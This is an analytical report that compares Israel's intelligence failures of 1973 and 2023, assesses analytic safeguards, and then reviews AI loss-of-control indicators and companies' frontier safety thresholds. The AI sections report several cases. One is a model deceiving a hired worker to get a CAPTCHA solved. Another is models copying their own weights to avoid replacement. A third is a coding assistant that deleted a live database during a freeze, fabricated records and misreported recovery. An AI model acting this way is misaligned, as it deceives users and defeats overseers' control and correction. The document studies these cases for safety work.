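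The army's first inquiries did not cover its handling of the plan, so the chief of staff appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to investigate it, according to The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel*. Numa was still at work in July 2026, and his mandate excludes the politicians. The Agranat Commission began six weeks after the 1973 war broke out, but three years after Hamas's attack Israel still has no such commission. A bill to create one passed its first vote 65 to 50 on 25 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026).

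### Compared with 1973

Some of Israel's explanations for the warning signs were almost the same in 2023 as in 1973. It interpreted the enemy's preparations as an exercise, citing earlier exercises, or as a response to fear of an Israeli attack. Captured documents show that Hamas did fear an Israeli strike after the holidays, but it was also planning its own attack, so its fear was no reason for Israel to relax. In both years, a small force held the border because the army expected to be warned of an attack.

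Worry about exposing a source also did harm in both 1973 and 2023. Zeira left his listening devices off and learned nothing from them, whereas in 2023 the source worked but the army held back partly to protect it. The Agranat Commission had written about Zeira's devices, "The existence of the sources is not an end in itself," but Ilnai could find no written army doctrine since then on when to risk a source.

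After 1973 Israel gave AMAN a devil's advocate unit. It also strengthened the intelligence staffs of the commands and divisions, on the theory that people close to the border would raise the alarm sooner. That theory failed in Gaza, where the division's own intelligence officer dismissed V. Southern Command had also folded its "indications and warnings" department into a new "Intelligence Center" in 2018 and moved its collection work to the division. AMAN's monopoly had been a weakness in 1973, but by 2023 several bodies each watched a part of Hamas and no one was responsible for the whole.

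Israel could see far less in 2023 than in 1973, when it had air photographs of 850 Syrian tanks and an agent close to Sadat. Gaza is small, crowded and hard for agents to enter, and Israel had moved intelligence resources from there to Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. It had also built a barrier that its commanders trusted. According to the army's inquiry, quoted by Dawn (2025), Israel relied too heavily "on intelligence, barriers, and defensive measures alone".

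Dissent was also weaker than in 1973. Most of AMAN's senior specialists may have expected war by 5 October 1973. Before Hamas attacked, according to testimony to Numa's panel, only two or three junior non-commissioned officers insisted that its plan was usable. Hanauer and Connell count many more, including the young women who watched the border cameras. Ilnai's sources say that no intelligence officer proposed an alert on the last night, so there was no disagreement to report upwards.

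### Is "the conception" too easy an explanation?

Israelis immediately blamed the "konceptzia", the term they had used for the mistaken strategic assumption of 1973, and it fits V.'s treatment well. But blaming a shared belief can obscure who was responsible. In its inquiries, the army blamed entrenched assumptions and drew no conclusions about individuals.

*Bringing Politics Back In* argues that psychological and organisational explanations both overlook civilian leaders, whose worldviews and priorities determine whether they challenge a warning or ignore it. Benjamin Netanyahu's governments wanted quiet in Gaza, and that policy affected where the intelligence services looked and how cautiously the army acted. Ynetnews reports that Netanyahu heard of the attack plan in 2018. The argument explains the years before the attack better than the night before it, when the politicians knew almost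 nothing.

Other critics trace the failure further back. Baram and Ben Israel, in *Redefining vigilance*, describe a breakdown in the concept of early warning on which Israel's security doctrine depends. Guterman, Siman Tov and Eran argue in a Hebrew study that warning of war vanished from Israel's security thinking and, over several decades, ceased to be AMAN's central purpose. If these critics are right, correcting the wrong belief about Hamas would not have been enough.

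The word best explains the cases where people received a sign and found a harmless reason for it, as they did with the exercises and the SIM cards. It does not explain why nobody told Halevi about "Jericho Wall", or why the troops he asked for never reached the tunnel. Halevi was also not complacent in the way Zeira had been. He had learned to distrust reassurance, and his note to himself is much like what a student of 1973 should have written. But he misjudged the size of the attack, which he had not thought to question.

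## Which safeguards have intelligence services tried, and do they work?

When Hamas attacked, Israel had been adding safeguards to its intelligence system for nearly fifty years. Each addressed a particular fault, so one successful attack doesn't prove they are all useless. But intelligence services have adopted many more safeguards than they have tested, so for most of them there is little evidence of whether they work apart from the occasional disaster.

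### More than one estimator

The Agranat Commission wanted Israel's ministers to hear several intelligence estimates, rather than the one they had heard in 1973. It recommended an intelligence adviser to the prime minister from outside the army, a stronger research unit in the Foreign Ministry and a new analysis unit in the Mossad, according to *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning* (Roll, 2025). Researchers in AMAN, Israel's military intelligence directorate, would keep to military matters. The commission doubted that soldiers were the best judges of foreign policy, and Sadat's reasons for going to war had been largely political.

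The Mossad and the Foreign Ministry took on more analysis, but AMAN remained the main national estimator. Zvi Zamir, who had headed the Mossad during the war, later blamed AMAN's resistance and the politics of 1974 for this. In his account, the foreign and defence ministers did not want the new prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, to gain so much authority over intelligence, and Rabin did not think it was worth a quarrel. Three more panels examined the arrangement after 2003. One wanted to give political intelligence to the Mossad, and another wanted an intelligence staff for the prime minister. The third, in 2007, advised AMAN to improve its strategic analysis as long as no other body replaced it.

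AMAN also reformed itself in the late 1990s. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes how it brought analysts and collectors closer together and began to offer ministers policy recommendations, separately from its estimates. Kuperwasser, a former senior intelligence officer, recognised that analysts also need some distance from the people they advise. That distance matters because, in Roll's view, the mistaken belief about Hamas came to a considerable extent from the politicians. Analysts who help to make a policy will probably find it harder to report that it rests on a mistake.

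By 2023 AMAN shared responsibility for analysing Gaza with the Shin Bet, and neither expected an attack. A second service helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two services each miss one attack in five and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only one attack in 25. If they share the assumption that causes the mistakes, they will both miss one in five. The second service then catches no additional attacks, and its agreement with the first is not independent confirmation.

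A second service also adds false alarms. If each service gives a false alarm in 10 percent of quiet months, independently of the other, a government that acts on either one's warnings will respond to a false alarm in 19 percent of those months. The added warning may justify the extra false alarms, but nobody seems to have measured the real rates. The case for rival services therefore rests mostly on plausibility, and it is strongest when they have different sources and start from different beliefs.

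### The devil's advocate

Rival services can drift into agreement, so a government can also appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to disagree. The title comes from an office that Pope Sixtus V created in the late sixteenth century to test candidates for sainthood. Marchio's *Analytical Tradecraft* (2023) recounts a largely forgotten American attempt to set up a similar role for intelligence after the 1973 war. Pascovich's *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence* describes the aim as encouraging both analysts and decision-makers to doubt the prevailing view, if necessary by making an artificial case against it.

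AMAN's version is a small review department known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is likely". Its officers criticise the research division's papers and write their own arguing the contrary case. They can send these to the head of AMAN and to senior decision-makers without the research division's approval, but they cannot change the official estimate.

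The department did its job in 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports, citing Channel 12, that the department's head challenged the prevailing view of Hamas four times in the last weeks before the attack. He wrote notes on 21 and 26 September, which went to decision-makers throughout the army and the government. He also spoke at AMAN's annual strategic assessment on the 26th and at a weekly debate before AMAN's chief the next day. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the Palestinian Authority, its rival in the West Bank, was recovering and Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia.

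This account comes from a letter he wrote in December, after the attack, though hindsight is less likely to alter dated notes than memories. His warning, as quoted, covered Hamas's motive but not the kind of confrontation to expect, and Hamas had started several that involved only rockets. The sergeant known as V. had evidence of the kind of attack, in the captured plan and the rehearsals that matched it, but there is no sign that anyone combined this with the warning about motive. Southern Command's red teams had endorsed the accepted view.

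A devil's advocate is also easy to ignore. If an officer argues against every estimate, he objects just as often when the estimate is right as when it is wrong, so his objection has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives a general no evidence either way. The general has to judge the argument itself, which he may not have time to do. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues also reported in 2001 that groups in experiments came up with better ideas when one member really disagreed with them than when someone had been assigned to disagree.

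The devil's advocate department produced a warning in the right month, but it made no difference. This is one case, and nobody outside AMAN can say how often the department's earlier papers changed an estimate. Still, a service that relies on a devil's advocate needs a way to make people who hold the accepted view answer the objection.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysts can also use a procedure that forces them to consider alternatives without bringing in an opponent. The best-known procedure is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer designed to reduce confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing belief.

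The analyst first lists the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who think differently, and then lists the evidence. Heuer tells analysts to include their own assumptions as evidence, because an assumption may decide the question. The analyst then makes a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and works along each row, marking whether that item is consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis.

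In the earlier worked example, analysts assume that a hostile neighbour won't attack without long-range bombers, which it doesn't have.

| Evidence | Exercise | Fear of being attacked | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour announces an exercise | C | C | C |
| It cancels leave | C | C | C |
| It moves bridging equipment to the border river | C | I | C |
| Its ally flies families home | I | C | C |
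| It has no long-range bombers | C | C | I |

The analyst next removes rows that do not distinguish between the hypotheses. In this example, those rows are the announcement and the cancelled leave, although an analyst who expected an exercise might have found both reassuring. The analyst then checks each column to find the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies, because evidence that fits one hypothesis usually fits others too.

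Each hypothesis in this table has one inconsistency, so the count is a tie, and the analyst has to ask which entries the result depends on. The missing bombers are the only evidence against an attack, and they count against it only if the assumption holds. Without the assumption, attack is the only hypothesis that fits all the evidence. Finally, the analyst reports how likely each hypothesis is and names future events that would change the conclusion.

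The method's main attraction is that it makes assumptions visible. If AMAN had made such a table on 5 October 1973, the Concept would have been one row among several. But an analyst who was sure of the Concept could have marked that row as strongly inconsistent with an attack and kept expecting peace. Heuer writes in his chapter on the method that the analyst, not the matrix, must make the decision.

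The arithmetic is also crude. The evacuation and the bridges each get one letter, though the evacuation may be far stronger evidence. The count leaves out how likely each hypothesis was beforehand, so three hypotheses can tie even if exercises are a hundred times more common than attacks.

### What the trials found

In a comparison published in 2000, Robert Folker, an American air force sergeant, found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) had a significant advantage over less formal approaches (Federation of American Scientists, 2006). Most later trials have not found this advantage.

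In the most detailed study, *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned half of a group of 50 trainee analysts to a half-day course in ACH. The trainees worked at a British intelligence organisation and had an average of 14 months' experience. All of them then had to judge which tribe a captured man belonged to, in an invented region where four tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. They had 12 facts about him, such as the language he spoke, and knew how common each was in every tribe. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe was the Conda, with a probability of 46 percent, followed by the largest tribe, with 31 percent.

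| | Taught ACH | Not taught ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took account of how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Both groups did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right one time in four. The course taught useful habits, as the second and third rows show. But nearly everyone who had taken it ignored the sizes of the tribes, which were the priors in this problem and which ACH does not take into account. Twenty of the 25 also ended with at least two tribes tied, as in the neighbour's table, because the method turns precise percentages into a few coarse marks.

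Few of the trained analysts used ACH as Heuer intended. Only five relied solely on inconsistent evidence, and most weighed the evidence on both sides, as the untrained analysts did. Dhami and colleagues note that even the British defence ministry's handbook teaches a different scoring rule under the name ACH. The trial therefore measured what analysts do after a short course, which is probably what an intelligence service most needs to know. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that the same ACH-trained analysts gave slightly less accurate and less coherent probabilities than the untrained analysts.

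With 25 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The problem was also much simpler than a real one, since it supplied every hypothesis and involved no deception. And the trial did not test the fault that mattered most in 1973, a settled belief, because participants had no prior beliefs about the invented tribe in the problem.

Other experiments came closer to that. In a trial with 24 people, the evidence at first favoured one hypothesis and later favoured another. ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis, but not among experienced people, who were less biased to begin with. It did not seem to make people more willing to change their minds. Another experiment tested the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches to analysts, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons before 2003. ACH did not significantly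 reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people read the evidence. This experiment was also small, and had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit.

Confirmation bias may also be less common among analysts than Heuer supposed. When researchers gave evidence tables to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, only 19 percent appeared to rely on supporting evidence alone, while 66 percent balanced evidence for and against. But the participants had no stake in the answer, whereas AMAN's leaders had held the Concept for years and had told the government it was right.

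Simpler methods have done better in tests. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment in which people discounted unwelcome evidence less after imagining how they would respond if it pointed the other way. When Soviet families were leaving Egypt in early October 1973, an AMAN analyst could have asked what he would have concluded if they had been arriving. Dhami and colleagues also cite a training game that reduced bias for at least two months after people played it once. No one has tested either method on analysts facing a real enemy, but both have more support than ACH as a whole.

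### Checking the key assumptions

A key assumptions check is more direct than ACH. Analysts write down their current conclusion and every belief it depends on, including those they usually leave unstated. For each belief, they ask why they are confident in it, what could make it false, whether it was once true but no longer is, and how the conclusion would change without it.

The third question mattered most in 1973, because Marwan's reports about Sadat's plans were out of date. If AMAN had written the date of the evidence beside each assumption, someone might have noticed.

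Brookings recommends a separate meeting for this, with outsiders from other fields, at the start of planning and again when circumstances change. A further meeting would consider only how a new piece of information affects the underlying assumptions. Brookings also recommends that analysts keep a developed alternative in reserve and direct some intelligence collection towards it. It thinks such a meeting in 1973 would probably have led the Israelis to look harder at what Egypt would count as a victory.

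That is a guess, and Shalev's record counts against it. He said he was willing to reconsider the Concept, but this never changed his estimates. People can go through a list of assumptions and approve each one. Assumptions checks are sensible and take little effort, but nobody knows how often they change a conclusion, because the published experiments have concentrated on ACH and there seems to be no comparable trial of these checks.

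### Numbers and visible dissent

In October 1973, Israel's ministers could not tell from the phrase "low probability" how low AMAN thought the probability of war was, or how many of its analysts disagreed. Giving them numbers for both would have helped.

Suppose five of AMAN's six senior specialists put the chance of war at 80 percent and the sixth put it at 5 percent. Their average is 67.5 percent. If instead only one specialist said 80 percent and the other five said 5, which is closer to the Egypt desk's account, the average is 17.5 percent. Both averages are far above the 2 percent at which mobilisation was worthwhile in the earlier worked example, so on these figures the ministers would not have needed to know which camp was larger.

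Some evidence supports averaging analysts' probabilities. In the trial that found no benefit from ACH, Mandel and colleagues made the probabilities more accurate by correcting and then pooling them. The correction is needed because people often give probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent. Most of the Dutch analysts did this with only two hypotheses. For example, if an analyst gives three rival explanations 60, 40 and 30 percent, the total is 130, and dividing each figure by 1.3 gives about 46, 31 and 23.

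Pooling estimates cancels out individual errors, but not an error that everyone shares. In 2023 there were few dissenters to include in an average, and the most persistent were too junior to have been asked for an estimate. If an analyst has counted an assumption twice, expressing the judgment as a number also makes it more precise without correcting the error.

Written dissent lets ministers see the reasons for a disagreement. AMAN has allowed analysts to write memos that differ from their own department's view, and American estimates sometimes record an agency's dissent in the text. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau said it did not see a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The bureau was right, but the United States still went to war. Visible dissent makes it harder for leaders to claim that nobody told them,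 but there is little evidence that it changes their decisions.

### Acting on what the enemy can do

All these safeguards try to improve an estimate. A government can also decide in advance how it will respond if the enemy reaches a certain strength, so that some of its actions don't depend on the estimate. For example, Israel might send another brigade to the Golan whenever Syria has more than 400 tanks near the front line, whatever AMAN thinks Syria intends.

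Analysts cannot use an assumption about intentions to explain away such a trigger, and a fixed number stays the same as people get used to a larger force. Syria passed 400 between the spring of 1973 and October, so under this hypothetical rule Israel would have sent the brigade before the war. The Agranat Commission's criticism of Elazar implied a similar standard.

By Zeira's count of Egypt's earlier exercises, a rule that called up the reserves whenever Egypt massed troops would have produced three false alarms and one success. If the successful call-up had prevented the whole loss, the rule would have been worthwhile as long as that loss exceeded the cost of four call-ups. Given Israel's losses in the war, that seems likely. But an enemy who learns the rule can trigger it deliberately until the defender can no longer afford to call up its reserves.

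A rule can also be based on the wrong threat, such as the small raid that Southern Command expected, and that rule would not have helped on 7 October. A stronger garrison would have been required if the rule were based on what Hamas had practised, but someone would first have had to accept the rehearsals as evidence of what Hamas could do.

Since 2023, some Israeli military thinkers have concluded that nobody can reliably judge an enemy's intentions, and that Israel must be able to win even when warning fails. Roll thinks it premature to give up on strategic intelligence, but reports that Israel has begun to act on worst-case assumptions in Syria, where it intervenes far more than before. Acting on such assumptions is riskier than setting a tripwire on one's own side of the border, which lets a government reinforce a garrison without changing its view of its neighbour. A government that assumes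 the worst may attack a neighbour that meant no harm, or miss a real change for the better. When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to begin making peace, AMAN still thought the visit might be part of a deception.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

The best data on the effect of false alarms come from weather warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and reported in 2009 that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. But Jungkyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found in 2019 that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents said they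 took shelter.

A 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn suggests that warnings would work better if they included probabilities. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the rate of false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice. They followed it more often, and made better decisions, when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing. A forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance of freezing is not proved wrong if the night stays warm, and the same should be true of an intelligence service that gives a 20 percent chance of war when no war follows.

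Generals get far fewer warnings than householders, but AMAN after May 1973 and the Gaza Division's commander in 2023 both seem to have remembered the false ones. Both cases were failures, so they can't show how often commanders respond properly to a second alarm. They do suggest that the first response should be easy enough to repeat.

### Which safeguards deserve the most trust?

Of the safeguards tested on analysts, pooling numerical probabilities has the best measured support, though from a single small trial. Considering the opposite and attaching probabilities to warnings have both worked in experiments with ordinary people. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has had the fairest test and has mostly failed it. A review of six experiments found little or no overall benefit and some signs of harm, and advised intelligence services not to make the method compulsory. The parts that teach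 analysts to look for diagnostic evidence and test their conclusions may still be worth keeping.

Rival estimators and the devil's advocate were both in place in 2023 and did not prevent the surprise. This is evidence against relying on them, but weaker evidence than a failed trial would be, because nobody has a record of the mistakes they may have prevented in quieter years. So far, only plausible reasoning supports assumptions checks and actions fixed in advance. The argument for fixed actions is stronger, because they can work even when every analyst is wrong about what the enemy intends.

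## What warning indicators have been fixed in advance for AI?

By late 2026, both indicator lists and tripwires had been used to fix warning signs for AI in advance. An indicator list leaves somebody to judge what each observation means, while a tripwire pairs a condition with an action that must follow.

### A borrowed indicator list

The list that borrows most directly from the intelligence services came out in February 2026 from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Its authors, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, drew on four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers, on interviews, and on two crisis simulations. They propose seven indicators of loss of control:

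- **Scheming:** a system covertly pursues goals its operators did not intend while appearing to serve theirs.
- **Manipulation:** it picks out vulnerable users or weakly supervised situations and exploits them, or works with other AI systems to get around human control.
- **Deception:** it systematically creates false beliefs in people, by misstatement or omission.
- **Self-preserving behaviour:** it resists shutdown, correction or replacement, for example by hiding its errors.
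- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it seeks access, permissions or human help beyond what its operators allow.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but departs from it in new situations.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** its alignment with its operators' intentions gradually degrades while it is in use.

The paper keeps the distinction between indicators and indications, and accepts indications from laboratories as well as products. For some indicators, it names traces that a monitor could search for, such as unexpected network connections, which could indicate resource acquisition, or gaps in a model's visible reasoning, which could indicate scheming. Most of the indicators are as general as Grabo's "mobilization of manpower".

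The people who compiled the Cold War lists of warning indicators could draw on recent wars, but there has been no loss of control over AI on the feared scale. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that there is not yet hard evidence that AI could lead to one.

They conclude from the evidence that all seven indicators have already appeared. They describe eleven groups of cases but classify none under unauthorised resource acquisition. The nearest fit is a test before the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, in which the model claimed to have poor eyesight and got a hired worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots.

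Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give no likelihood ratios for their cases, which vary greatly in strength. One case, which they count as goal misgeneralisation, is a study of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code, about 12 percent of which had security flaws. But human programmers write insecure code too, and such flaws would appear whether or not anyone was about to lose control of an AI system, so the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1. In another case, models in an experiment occasionally copied their own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) to another server when they had reason to expect replacement. A checklist of indicators would count the two cases equally, although the second is much stronger evidence, even though the researchers had set up the situation to test for it.

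### The scale from 0 to 5

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose a colour-coded scale, modelled on systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels.

| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or products |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in products, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
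| 3, high | Several product incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators together; growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4, severe | Widespread product incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems able to act outside their intended limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; or a system successfully pursuing misaligned goals, with effects spreading through critical infrastructure |

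They take no position on which level applies now, but their evidence rules out the two lowest. Level 1 applies only if indications have appeared solely in research, and one of their cases happened in a product. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that nobody could restore the data.

It is harder to say how far above Level 1 this incident belongs. It meets three of the conditions listed for Level 4: Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see several indicators in it (deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming), they also see concealment, and the deletion was a measurable harm. But the wording leaves unclear whether one condition is enough or several must hold together. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also call the incident isolated and quickly contained, which sounds like Level 2.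 In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the three authors, explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. By that test, the incident falls below Level 4.

The scale does not assign an action to any level. It is supposed to help companies and governments prepare a proportionate response, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave the responses to later publications. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make the risk a national priority, but they do not specify what anyone should do if the level rises from 2 to 3.

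### Anthropic's thresholds

AI developers started with actions instead. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Most of these thresholds concern what a model can do, regardless of how it tends to behave. In that respect they resemble the hypothetical rule about Syrian tanks near the Golan.

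Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level and the required safeguards were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 kept a softer version of this commitment. A model that had passed a threshold needed a specified set of safeguards, and if Anthropic could not put them in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

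Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four thresholds:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
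- AI that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- AI that people rely on heavily in high-stakes settings, with enough access and capacity for subterfuge that it could plausibly commit sabotage and so raise the odds of a later catastrophe
- AI that can automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams

The third is closest to loss of control. A system can cross it without being misaligned, because the test is whether it could carry out such sabotage if directed to.

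A model crosses the fourth threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress runs at double the normal rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

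Under a clarification of July 2026, this second test is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but something else slows it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. For example, the test would not be met if human researchers came to produce half as much progress as before and AI made up the rest. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue steadily, and it wants the threshold to capture the start of a runaway acceleration. That aim is reasonable, but it means that a normal pace is not evidence that AI is contributing little. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

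Anthropic's staff assess the evidence and write a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors' models pose anyway. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if a model has crossed the research threshold and the published report omits information an outsider would need to judge the risk.

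When a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic must now analyse the risk and publish its analysis, and it has separate plans for safeguards at each threshold. Once a model has crossed the research threshold, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its close competitors can make strong arguments that their models are safe and Anthropic has not matched their protections. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. Competition is a real problem, but this arrangement adds another judgement between the warning sign and the action. Anthropic must first decide that a model has crossed the threshold and then assess what its rivals are doing, and a settled belief could affect either judgement.

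### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has kept a closer link between its thresholds and its actions. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. The company must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches High. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

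A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet this threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that it was rewriting the framework as models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company learns most about whether a threshold makes sense when a model comes close to it, which is a good reason to revise it then. But a strict threshold also burdens the company most at that point, so outsiders need to see the old and new wording side by side.

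OpenAI has added other measures that do not depend on a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this and described a full safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, as a goal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes, which isolate a model during research, followed by alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use it. Staff can justify using a sandbox without first recognising a warning sign.

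OpenAI also announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 sets "critical capability levels". A model reaches the level for cybersecurity if it gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The framework also covers misalignment, through levels of instrumental reasoning, which is a model's ability to work out intermediate steps that serve a goal. Those steps might include undermining human control. But Google DeepMind describes these levels as exploratory and illustrative, and does not give explicit criteria for how much misalignment risk it would accept.

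### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, covering how companies identify risks, analyse them, treat them and govern the process. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 percent, if a company did not mention the matter, to 100 percent. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

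| | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion, combined | 54% |

The last row matters because a company could triple the median score just by copying its peers.

Several of the weakest scores were for things a tripwire needs in order to work. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on stating thresholds in numbers, and none scored above 10 percent on setting numerical targets for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for users who try to get around them. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent. The best commitments to halt development scored 50 percent. Stelling and colleagues also found that no company had a real process for discovering kinds of risk not already on the list.

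These scores measure what companies wrote and not what they do. A company could also do well by stating a precise threshold that was far too high. The assessment covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, so its score does not apply to the rewritten one. (SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped to write the framework of the company in third place, G42, as the study discloses.)

Companies can also change a threshold as a model reaches it. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. The company's Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for cybersecurity in July 2025, and the final framework, released in August, no longer contained them.

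Anthropic had a related problem with its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which used to refer to AI that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that "many models already" did this if the words were taken at face value, but it considered that reading too literal because it did not match the risk the policy was about (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). In May it changed the wording to require that a model be able to substitute for a scarce expert. This demands more of the model, but the new version also covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, whereas the old one required far greater damage. The change may well have improved the threshold, but it still shows that a company can see that a model meets a threshold as written and decide that the wording was wrong.

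### A proposal for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues want minimum thresholds that apply to every company and that outsiders can check. For misuse of AI they start from expected harm, which they calculate for each type of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it.

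The several proposed thresholds for cybersecurity increase in severity. The lowest uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model crosses it if it completes the attack at least some of the time, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and a fixed test set-up. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished in 10 attempts. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 2 times out of 10 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 6 times out of 10.

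OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cybersecurity, so the result triggered no requirements. Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily. The proposed rule would have triggered stronger safeguards for both models.

The rule has a statistical weakness. Anterola and colleagues do not want it to depend on one lucky attempt, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success is always enough. One success in 10 attempts, for example, gives a lower limit of about 0.25 percent. The rule therefore amounts to "at least one success", and how often it misses a real capability depends on the number of attempts, which Anterola and colleagues ask testers to fix beforehand. A model whose true success rate is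 5 percent has a 60 percent chance of failing all 10 attempts, but only about a 5 percent chance of failing all 60.

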